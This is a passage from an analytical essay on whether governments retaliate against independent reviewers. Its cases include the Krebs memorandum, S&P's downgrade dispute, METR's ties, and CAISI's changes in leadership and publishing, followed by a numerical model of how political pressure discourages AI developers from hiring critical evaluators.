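A second, similar memorandum from the same month targeted Miles Taylor, a former homeland security official and critic of Trump, and suspended clearances at institutions associated with him. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks Associated with Miles Taylor* (2025) names the University of Pennsylvania as one of them. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but neither suggests that Trump was applying a neutral standard to former officials.

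The best defence of the memorandum is that a president has a strong claim to decide who sees the country's secrets. That covers Krebs's clearance but not his colleagues', because Trump accused nobody else at SentinelOne of anything. The company said that fewer than 10 of its employees held clearances and that it would cooperate, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*. The direct effect may therefore have been small. But companies need cleared staff for classified work, so any company thinking of hiring Krebs now had a reason to hesitate.

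This case comes closest of the five to punishing a developer for its choice of reviewer. But SentinelOne employed Krebs as an executive and had not commissioned a review from him, and the memorandum did not cancel any contract.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Three months earlier, the same administration had removed reviewers without criticising any of them. On January 20, 2025, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, on which Moussouris had served. The board's government and private experts investigated major cyber incidents. At the time they were looking into Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese-linked hackers who had got into at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels,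 including CSRB*.

Huffman said he wanted to eliminate "the misuse of resources" and focus the department on national security. His memo did not name the board, as TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* notes, and the department told the dismissed members that they could reapply.

Steven Bellovin (2025), a computer scientist at Columbia University, called the dismissals "based solely on politics" in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members*. He had served on or worked with two of the department's committees. He argued that the dismissals broke with how past governments had run such committees, and that the new members would tell the administration what it wanted to hear. His experience makes him a good witness on past practice, but he was predicting how the department would fill the seats. A break with custom also doesn't show that anyone objected to the old members'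 views or to the Salt Typhoon inquiry.

The dismissals look legitimate on several of the questions. The stated reason was not political, and the order covered every committee. It also came before the board had published anything on Salt Typhoon, so Huffman cannot have been reacting to its conclusions. But the timing can mislead, because someone who wanted to prevent those conclusions would also have acted before they appeared, although there is no evidence that Huffman wanted to prevent them.

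The remedy is harder to defend. Dismissing people and inviting them to apply again saves little, and Huffman could have let the board finish its investigation. In March the department announced it was terminating discretionary committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which fits an effort to cut costs better than the dismissals do. The dismissals disrupted an important inquiry, but the evidence doesn't show that politics was the reason. If the department re-created the board and admitted only the administration's supporters, Bellovin's reading would be much more convincing.

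### Standard and Poor's

Standard and Poor's (S&P) seemed to have a stronger claim of retaliation than the Cyber Safety Review Board's members, but still failed to prove it. S&P is a kind of paid reviewer that rates how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In August 2011 it lowered the US government's rating from AAA to AA+. In February 2013, under President Obama, the Justice Department sued S&P for fraud over ratings it had given mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. S&P responded that the government was punishing it for the downgrade.

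The circumstances were suspicious. The department sued only S&P, although its competitors had given similar securities top ratings (Carrier Management, 2015). S&P also said that Timothy Geithner, then Treasury secretary, phoned Harold McGraw, chairman of its parent company, after the downgrade. McGraw said Geithner told him that S&P had done an "enormous disservice" to itself and the country, and that its behaviour would be "looked at very carefully". BuzzFeed reported that Geithner denied making any threat. Judge David Carter cited the alleged call when he ordered the government to hand over documents relevant to the claim, according to MPA's *A federal judge has given Standard & Poor's a weapon*.

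But the government had good answers. Its lawyers told the court that the investigation had begun almost two years before the downgrade. Officials had also disputed the downgrade on its merits. After S&P gave the Treasury an advance copy of its report, the Treasury said it had found a $2 trillion error in the ten-year projections of US deficits and debt. S&P considered the error immaterial and went ahead, according to the Tax Policy Center. John Bellows, a Treasury official, complained that S&P had switched its main rationale from economics to politics. Economics One's *Treasury Versus S&P on the Downgrade* (2011) argued that S&P had not made a mathematical mistake. Whoever was right, arguing about the analysis is the proper way to object to a review.

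S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion. The Justice Department announced that the company had admitted letting business concerns affect its rating models, had agreed to withdraw the retaliation claim, and had acknowledged that the documents it received did not support that claim. The government produced some 290 million documents, according to *Remarks for Acting Associate Attorney General Stuart Delery*.

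A withdrawal that the other side demands as part of a settlement is weaker evidence than one a company offers freely. In FindKnowDo's *S&P Reaches Settlement with DOJ*, the commentator Lofchie found it curious that the government had insisted on the withdrawal, since the claim had no bearing on whether S&P was guilty. The government's insistence is a fair reason to discount the withdrawal somewhat. But S&P had spent two years looking for proof, backed by a court order, and presumably would have used a damaging email if it had found one.

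S&P's complaint that it had been singled out weakened in January 2017, when Moody's, a rival, agreed to pay nearly $864 million over its own ratings of mortgage securities, according to the Justice Department. But that settlement came after S&P had publicly complained of unequal treatment, so it cannot show why the government pursued S&P first. The early start of the investigation also doesn't rule out that anger over the downgrade affected the later decision to sue. Still, the suit concerned real misconduct, and S&P never showed that the suit was political.

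### METR's funding and personal ties

The September 2026 argument about METR is the hardest of the five cases because METR's critics mixed legitimate and political objections. It began after Dario Amodei named METR as a suitable embedded evaluator.

METR does have personal ties to the companies. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and became independent in 2023. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that other staff came from Anthropic. METR had also investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the incident's lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's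 nonprofit foundation.

METR has acknowledged part of this itself. In a report that Gyges quotes, it disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that under the independence rules for accountants it would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic, an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

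The case about money is weaker. Infobae reports that METR raised $71 million in six months from donors that include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and organisations linked to effective altruism. Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund foundations that support METR. If so, some of METR's donors would have more to give when Anthropic does well. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays the claim without checking it.

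Some of Bass's chain holds up. Forbes estimated in November 2025 that Moskovitz and his wife had moved an Anthropic stake worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. But Good Ventures' tax filing does not name Anthropic, and the head of Coefficient Giving wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Protos itemises only grants to a journalism centre and gives no figure for money from either foundation to METR. METR could largely settle the matter by publishing how much of its budget comes from people or foundations that hold shares in the companies it reviews.

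METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, and a spokesperson told Curi that Christiano had joined OpenAI's board after the investigation ended. The timing helps, but people usually discuss a board seat before they accept it, so a fuller answer would include when those discussions began. METR's description of itself summarises its conflict-of-interest policy, which is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. The remaining concern is METR's reliance on free access and tokens, which arguably makes it operationally dependent on the companies. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

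METR's record offers some reassurance about its independence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and said the survey results Anthropic cited were little evidence about the overall risk. A reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic could have left out both criticisms. But even a friendly reviewer may criticise details, so Infobae seems right to conclude only that there is no evidence that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions.

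#### Who was an official

Much of the criticism came from private citizens. Bass and Gyges are writers, and The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) is commentary in a conservative outlet. The article mixes the two kinds of objection. It complains that Christiano once shared a house with Amodei, which is a tie worth knowing about, and that METR has "globalist roots", which is a political label. A simple check is to delete the political words and see whether an objection remains.

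According to Infobae, David Sacks criticised METR by name and questioned its independence because of its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. His official role is unclear. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* reported in March that he would keep his duties as AI czar, but Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, called him a Trump adviser and former czar. He has influence with the president, but that doesn't mean he can cancel an order.

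Curi reports that some White House officials, whom she does not name, saw existing evaluators as too close to the leading AI companies. This is also an objection about ties. The objections from named officials were more ideological. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and the department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner does not report that either mentioned METR, but the department buys AI, so developers had a reason to pay attention.

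A memo attacking effective altruism also circulated in the White House that month. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that it attacked Amodei and was written by a political adviser to Trump who worked outside the White House. An attack on effective altruism is not quite an attack on a party, since some Democrats dislike the movement too. It can also overlap with a concern about a reviewer's ties to a company when the movement's donors fund both the reviewer and people at the company under review. An official with that concern should be able to point to the money or the job, but Michael's remark and the department's post were about beliefs.

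The standard may also have been uneven. A White House official told Curi that AI companies have the most expertise, and the White House preferred to let the industry police itself. If closeness to a company is a reason to distrust METR, it is a stronger reason to distrust the company's own staff. An official could fairly reply that nobody mistakes self-assessment for independent review, so a better comparison is Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. Anyone who objects to METR's ties should object at least as strongly to Accenture's.

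Neither Curi nor Scribner reports that an official responded to METR's findings or told a developer to drop METR. By mid-October, METR was working inside Anthropic, which was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Disclosure, recusal and extra reviewers would address most complaints about METR's ties, and having SecureBio and Accenture involved helps if they check some of the same things as METR. Elon Musk suggested that rival AI companies could review one another, but that would replace the problem of METR's friendships with the problem of commercial rivalry.

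### How free officials are to choose their advisers

An elected government has a good case for choosing the experts it listens to, and nobody is entitled to a seat on a government committee. Voters can remove a president who makes bad decisions but not his advisers, so it makes sense for him to pick them. Risk assessment also involves values. Two reviewers may agree on how often a model helps with hacking but disagree about whether that is too often, so an official who wants advice from people who share the government's priorities is not necessarily distorting the science. Officials also need to speak frankly to advisers, which they may not do with someone who campaigns against them.

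All of that supports giving a government wide freedom to choose its advisers, even for political reasons. It also makes the Cyber Safety Review Board dismissals easier to defend than they might seem, given the disruption to the Salt Typhoon inquiry. The drawback, as Bellovin described, is that a government may hear only what it wants to hear.

But that argument is about the advice a government takes, and developers take advice too. Officials who distrust METR can ignore its reports or ask the government's own testers to look at the model. Before buying a model, an agency can reasonably ask for a second review by someone it trusts. If officials penalise a developer for consulting METR, they are choosing the developer's advisers as well as their own. Trump went that far when he suspended clearances at SentinelOne.

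A government's freedom to choose its advisers doesn't entitle it to invent reasons for rejecting a reviewer. If it prefers another adviser, it can say so. A reviewer who is falsely accused of bias or misconduct can lose work well outside government.

A court would apply its own tests for unlawful retaliation, so the verdicts below are judgements about motive and not about legality.

| Case and government | What the objection concerned | Same standard for the other side? | Findings answered? | Reason before or after findings? | Did the remedy fit? | Verdict |
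|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaszeta (UK, Conservative, 2023) | Opinions | No, the check looked for criticism of the government | No findings at issue | Before his talk, but officials later changed which rule they cited | No | Political |
| Krebs and SentinelOne (US, Trump, 2025) | Alleged abuse of office, and his finding on the 2020 election | No sign of one | Trump called the finding false without giving evidence | Over four years after | Arguably for Krebs, not for his colleagues | Political, most clearly for SentinelOne |
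| Cyber Safety Review Board (US, Trump, 2025) | Use of resources | Yes, every committee lost its members | None yet on Salt Typhoon | Before | Poorly | Political motive unproven |
| Standard and Poor's (US, Obama, 2011–2015) | Business ties and rating methods | Partly, since Moody's settled later | Yes, the Treasury disputed the downgrade | Investigation before the downgrade, lawsuit after | Yes, for the conduct S&P admitted | Political motive unproven, and S&P withdrew the claim |
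| METR (US, Trump, 2026) | Ties, according to Sacks and unnamed officials; named officials attacked effective altruism | Doubtful | No reported answer | Before its work inside Anthropic, after earlier reviews | No reported exclusion | Concern about ties legitimate, attack on beliefs political |

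## When the tester is a government body

A developer that wants to avoid arguments about METR's connections or Katie Moussouris's politics could ask the government to test its model instead. Officials are unlikely to dismiss their own testers as partisan outsiders, and those testers may know about threats unknown to private reviewers. But officials may also be able to give government testers orders, which they cannot give private reviewers.

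Before relying on a government tester, a developer should find out who appoints its head and who can remove them, because a head whom a politician can dismiss at will has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. The developer should also ask who can stop the body from publishing, whom its staff report to both formally and in practice, and whether the developer may publish the results itself. It can negotiate for that right in advance, and if it succeeds, an order silencing the tester does much less damage.

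### Two directors gone in four months

CAISI, the US testing body, belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The department created it in November 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. Congress has not written its duties into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so the Commerce secretary can change them by announcement. Howard Lutnick did so in June 2025, when he renamed the institute and promised a "pro-innovation" body, according to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

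In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he was gone within days. The official explanation, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, was that the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised the scientific leadership of Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, but neither statement identified a problem with Burns.

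Unnamed sources gave a more political reason. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal story, which ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that some officials linked the decision to the administration's feud with the company. The accounts also differ on whether Burns had started work. Mitchell wrote that the department was still bringing him on board, while Transformer reported that he was four days into the job.

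A former Anthropic employee would have had a conflict of interest in testing Anthropic's models, and officials could have said so. But Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was CAISI's head of AI safety that summer, so a general rule against people from the big developers does not explain the decision well. A director does have more power than a staff member, and keeping one from Anthropic out of all work on the company would have been awkward. Hostility to Anthropic still seems the more likely reason, though the direct evidence for it comes from unnamed sources in news reports.

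Fall resigned in July, after about three months as director. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, a department spokesperson told Axios. In an August letter, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the White House's removal of both directors. But Khanna also wrote that Fall resigned, so the letter is weak evidence that anyone pushed him out. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

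### What the centre may publish

The Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order on reviewing models before release. A White House spokeswoman did not address the halt in her reply, but said the whole administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross.

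The administration had a security argument, since a detailed account of a model's hacking ability could help attackers choose their tools. Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to count for more in these tests. Other officials saw a dispute over authority and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. None of the Journal's sources linked the halt to a particular finding, so the halt looks more like a struggle for control than an attempt to suppress one report.

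Some Republicans objected too. Senator Ted Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA in testing but asked Cairncross to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He cited CAISI's earlier reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The centre published some assessments of Chinese models despite the halt. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on July 17, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, followed six days later. In the joint tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. So the government was still willing to publish results that showed a Chinese model trailing American ones. Khanna complained that even the reports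 on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which CAISI had been told to study in Trump's own AI Action Plan.

The centre also kept issuing guidance. In October it published advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, written with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On November 24 it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much models help people do things they otherwise could not. Developers can use guidance to test their models, but it doesn't include results for those models.

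In May, CAISI announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The announcement later disappeared from the website. The Journal's unnamed sources said White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished the executive order, and Transformer reported that the Commerce Department gave no explanation. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that its testing continued, but the public lost an official record of which companies had agreed to take part.

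### A new name and new managers

The centre's second change of name came from an order that applied across the government, so there is no reason to think that Trump was singling out the testers. On September 29 he ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term was meant to reflect the technology's "full promise and opportunity", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

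The change in who manages the centre is more important. In October The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be April, the month Burns left.

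The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on November 8 that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who withheld their names to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. The two reports support each other, but both rely on unnamed sources, and neither gives an example of a finding that the White House changed.

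Critics fear that the White House could now alter or mute the centre's findings. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Both sides could be right. An informal reporting line is a problem even if nobody has abused it yet, because a White House official could ask for a change by phone without leaving a record that outsiders could find.

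Cairncross lost his job later in November. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the change, who said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. His successor, Kirsten Davies, who came from the Defense Department, may let the centre publish more, but whoever follows her could reverse that just as easily.

### Whether a company can publish the results itself

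This check is the hardest of the four to run from outside. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found nothing, or it or the companies may have kept its findings private.

The answer may also depend on which agency runs the test. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's evaluations as unclassified and its agreements with developers as voluntary, so a company can at least ask for a right to publish. The June order set up a separate, classified process for measuring how well models can hack. According to Budd's letter, the NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, so a company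 might never see the results, let alone be free to release them.

### The request about British testers

A developer could look for a government tester abroad, but the White House has limited that option too. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg, so the evidence is firmer than for the White House reporting line. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from Cairncross's office.

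The administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is a sensible reason to delay sharing models that are good at finding software flaws, because it gives agencies time to repair their own systems. The official said this was already the policy for "every new frontier model", but Bloomberg called it a change. The British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. If the policy already existed, either the Americans had secured their systems before allowing the British test, or officials had not applied the policy consistently.

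None of the coverage mentions a complaint about the institute's competence, ties or politics, so the request looks like a decision about who gets access to American technology. A little evidence suggests another motive. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had spent that week promoting the institute for a leading role in AI regulation and safety, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But the security reason is enough to explain a delay, though it would be less convincing if the American review took a long time, and the reports mention no deadline.

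The White House made a request, and nobody has reported that it came with a threat. But Lutnick had used export controls against Anthropic in June, so both companies knew the government could turn a request into an order. Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, and said it was working with the government to extend access beyond a set of US organisations.

British officials played down the effect. The government said the institute still worked closely with the United States and both companies, but added of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged the missing access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He stressed that the institute could still test a range of the most capable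 models.

### Is the British institute better protected?

The British institute has little more legal protection than the American one. Ministers set it up in 2023 inside a government department, without an Act of Parliament, and in 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute. It has no regulatory powers and, like CAISI, needs developers' consent to test their models.

The UK's AI Security Institute is stronger in practice than CAISI. Transformer reports that it has more than three times CAISI's staff and closer links to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives the institute influence but hardly makes it independent of the prime minister. Its better publication record is more reassuring, since developers have published its findings about their own models.

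Its main weakness is that it depends on American companies for access to the most important models. Even if Parliament gave it a director with a fixed term and a legal right to publish, the White House could still keep those models away from it.

Congress has more power to protect CAISSI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won both chambers in November have promised more oversight of AI. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but the White House could still remove a director or block a report unless the law also forbade that.

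### What a government test can replace

A government test can replace a private one when the question is narrow and technical, particularly if the answer depends on secret information. CAISSI concentrates on demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. When its testers compared American models with Kimi K3, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. An agency considering buying a model may also find a government result more persuasive than one from a reviewer it distrusts.

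CAISI is a poor substitute for a reviewer who is free to embarrass the government. Its mission includes serving as industry's main contact in Washington and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, which is hard to reconcile with publishing bad news about an American model. A test of a model's hacking skills also doesn't show whether the company keeps its safety promises. The administration seems to accept these limits. On December 3 the companies that signed Trump's accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

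Government testing also doesn't protect a developer from government action. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, and Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what happened. A developer that wants findings officials can't withhold still needs a private reviewer, even if officials dislike the one it picks.

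## How pressure changes what developers and reviewers do

A government can discourage developers from hiring critics without punishing anyone, because developers who expect trouble will avoid critics on their own. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or work because they fear a penalty.

### From a remark to a weaker review

The process starts when an official signals that he dislikes a reviewer. He risks almost nothing, and if he speaks anonymously, as someone did about Katie Moussouris, he can deny it later.

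Developers have no statistics to help them predict what he might do, so they look at what has happened to other companies. After the June 2026 export controls, an unnamed person familiar with the dispute told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." The controls probably had nothing to do with Moussouris, but Techdirt thought they did, and a rival developer could easily have thought so too. That belief would deter the developer just as much if it were wrong.

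A developer that sees a risk of procurement penalties can reduce it in several ways. It can hire a reviewer whom no one in government objects to. It can keep the critic but ask a narrower question, such as whether a filter blocks known jailbreaks. Or it can let the critic examine everything but not publish the results. In each case, the developer can truthfully say it never asked anyone to change a finding.

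A politically safer reviewer may be honest and still find fewer problems. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites research showing that car owners who can choose their inspectors pick lenient ones. It also cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which monitors went easier on firms they had inspected before. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that AI auditors who hope for repeat business would be tempted to do the same. These examples involve commercial motives, but political pressure gives a developer another reason to choose a lenient reviewer. That reason is also easier to defend, because the developer can say it wants to avoid controversy.

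The critic loses income and, often more importantly, access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that developers hold the data, logs and models, and so largely decide who tests what and what the public sees. A reviewer who goes a year without access to new models has less to publish, and an official can then plausibly object that she is out of date.

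Outsiders still publish reviews, and their reports may look as thorough as before. Readers would struggle to notice a decline in quality, because even a good evaluation leaves many questions unanswered. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the settings tested.

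### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. A developer is choosing between two reviewers before it releases a model. The critical reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw, and the safe one has a 20% chance. Missing the flaw would cost the company $200 million, so the critic is worth (0.30 − 0.20) × $200 million, or $20 million, more than the safe reviewer.

The developer also has $1 billion of government business, and worries that hiring the critic could cost it all of that. If it puts the chance at 2%, the expected loss is $20 million, which exactly cancels the critic's advantage. Above 2%, the safe reviewer is the better choice. The general rule is:

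threshold = (extra chance of finding the flaw × cost of missing it) ÷ business at risk

The more a company sells to the government, the more easily officials can scare it. If it has $200 million at risk, the threshold is 10%, and it would want fairly solid evidence of a threat. The threshold falls to 0.4% when $5 billion is at risk, so one hostile remark in the press might be enough.

Suppose the developer estimates the risk of a penalty at 3%. It could also lower that risk by limiting the critic's scope or keeping her work secret.

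| Choice | Chance of finding a serious flaw | Added chance of losing $1 billion | Value compared with the safe reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe reviewer, published | 0.20 | 0 | $0 |
| Critic, published | 0.30 | 3% | −$10 million |
| Critic, narrow scope, published | 0.25 | 0.5% | +$5 million |
| Critic, full scope, kept secret | 0.30 | 0.5% | +$15 million |

On these numbers, the developer does best by hiring the critic in secret. It still learns about the flaws, so the model may end up just as safe, but customers and the public never see the report. Pressure can therefore greatly reduce what the public knows, even when developers still take criticism seriously in private.

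### Why there may be no penalties to count

Suppose ten developers are in this position and cannot opt for secrecy or a narrower scope. If they all know the risk is 1%, all ten hire critics, and there is about a 10% chance that the government punishes at least one of them. If the risk rises to 3%, all ten switch to safe reviewers and the government punishes nobody, so the stronger threat produces fewer penalties. Someone who counted only punished companies would wrongly conclude that the government had become more tolerant.

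The reviews wouldn't reveal much either. Ten critics would find three serious flaws on average, compared with two for ten safe reviewers. Telling those rates apart reliably would take around 290 reviews of each kind (assuming a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, were internal. That leaves about 166, too few for such a test even if they were all comparable.

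There is no documented case of a developer losing a contract for hiring a critic. This could be because fear of punishment strongly deters developers from hiring critics, or because officials don't intend to punish anyone. How companies behave when they feel threatened would be better evidence.

### What the example leaves out

A tough reviewer's approval is worth more to a developer's other customers. If that approval added $15 million in profit from banks and hospitals, the threshold would rise from 2% to 3.5%. A company that drops a critic also risks a scandal if the reason becomes public.

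Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state designate qualified evaluators but doesn't require developers to use one. A legal duty stops a developer from skipping the audit, but if the developer picks the auditor, it can still pick the most lenient one who qualifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends standardised terms of engagement to prevent this.

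Other omissions make deterrence stronger than the example suggests. Some of the harm from a missed flaw falls on people outside the company. If users bore half of the $200 million loss, a company that considered only its own half would have a threshold of 1%. The government can also make a company lose more than government business. In June, the export controls led Anthropic to shut off two models for all its customers.

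A developer choosing a reviewer should count only the political risk that the reviewer adds. If officials are hostile to the company anyway, an inoffensive reviewer gives it little protection. Anthropic may be in that position.

### Cybersecurity companies after the Krebs memorandum

In April 2025, days after President Trump ordered the suspension of security clearances at SentinelOne, Chris Krebs's employer, Reuters asked 33 of the largest US cybersecurity companies and three industry groups for comment (*Cybersecurity Industry Falls Silent as Trump Turns Ire on SentinelOne*, 2025). Eleven declined, including Microsoft, where Krebs had once worked, and 24 did not respond. Only the Cyber Threat Alliance, a trade group, commented on Trump's action, which its president condemned.

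That number is striking but not very informative by itself, because large companies routinely avoid commenting on a competitor's trouble and Reuters had no comparison, such as the response to a similar request about a less dangerous subject. The explanations people gave are more useful. One executive, who asked for anonymity because he feared retaliation, said that if the administration would crush Krebs, it could do the same to him. Moussouris, speaking more than a year before an official reportedly called her a radical Democrat, doubted that companies would publicly support SentinelOne, saying "the risk is just too high."

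SentinelOne's share price fell 7% the day after the memorandum, more than its peers' did, although the company expected no material effect on its business. A one-day fall is a noisy measure, but it suggests investors thought the damage could go well beyond a few clearances, and other companies' boards could see the fall too.

Reuters measured whether companies would speak, not whom they would hire, and none of this evidence shows that a company turned away a critic.

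### Law firms after the 2025 executive orders

Law firms provide better evidence because court records show which cases they take. In March and April 2025, Trump issued orders against firms whose lawyers or causes he disliked, and warned that their clients' government contracts could be at risk. Four firms sued and won. Nine made deals with the White House, pledging $940 million in free legal work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Rattles Top Law Firms Before Bowing Out of Court Fight*.

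Some law firms settled before Trump had acted against them, so a count of his orders would leave them out. Cadwalader's managing partner told staff that the firm had agreed to a deal after learning that Trump might issue an order against it, according to an email that Reuters (2025) reviewed.

Reuters interviewed more than 60 lawyers and analysed federal court dockets for lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn unlawful government decisions. The 50 largest law firms by revenue represented plaintiffs in about 3% of 865 such suits in the first months of Trump's second term, compared with almost 9% of 3,400 in his first term.

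The number of cases fell less than the percentages suggest. They work out at roughly 26 suits in six months, or about four a month, down from about six a month in the first term. Much of the fall in the firms' share came from everyone else suing at twice the earlier rate. Even so, the big firms did not take on more cases during the surge, as one might have expected, and some stopped altogether. Goodwin Procter took part in 15 of these suits in Trump's first term, including five in the opening months, but in none in 2025 by the time Reuters published. Nineteen other firms among the 100 highest-grossing had also sued in the first term but not yet in the second.

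A Washington Post count, summarised in Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025), shows a much steeper decline. Large firms represented plaintiffs in 15% of the cases challenging Trump's executive orders in 2025, down from 75% in his first term. That count covers a narrower and more political group of cases, which a firm afraid of Trump would have the most reason to avoid.

Reuters also contacted more than 70 civic groups that often sue the government. Of the 33 that responded, 27 feared losing access to legal help, and at least 12 said law firms had already backed away. Groups with a problem to report were probably more likely to respond, so the true share could be closer to 12 in 70 than 12 in 33.

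#### Help without a name on it

Some firms kept working but hid their involvement, as the invented example would predict. Vanessa Batters-Thompson, who runs the advocacy group DC Appleseed, told Reuters that at least three firms had agreed to do research for her only if she did not disclose their involvement without written consent. She had reviewed at least 1,000 such agreements over 15 years and had never seen that condition. A lawyer quoted in Law360's *BigLaw Shying Away From Some Pro Bono Work 'Out Of Fear'* said colleagues would still do research and analysis behind the scenes but hesitated to put their names on court filings and public reports.

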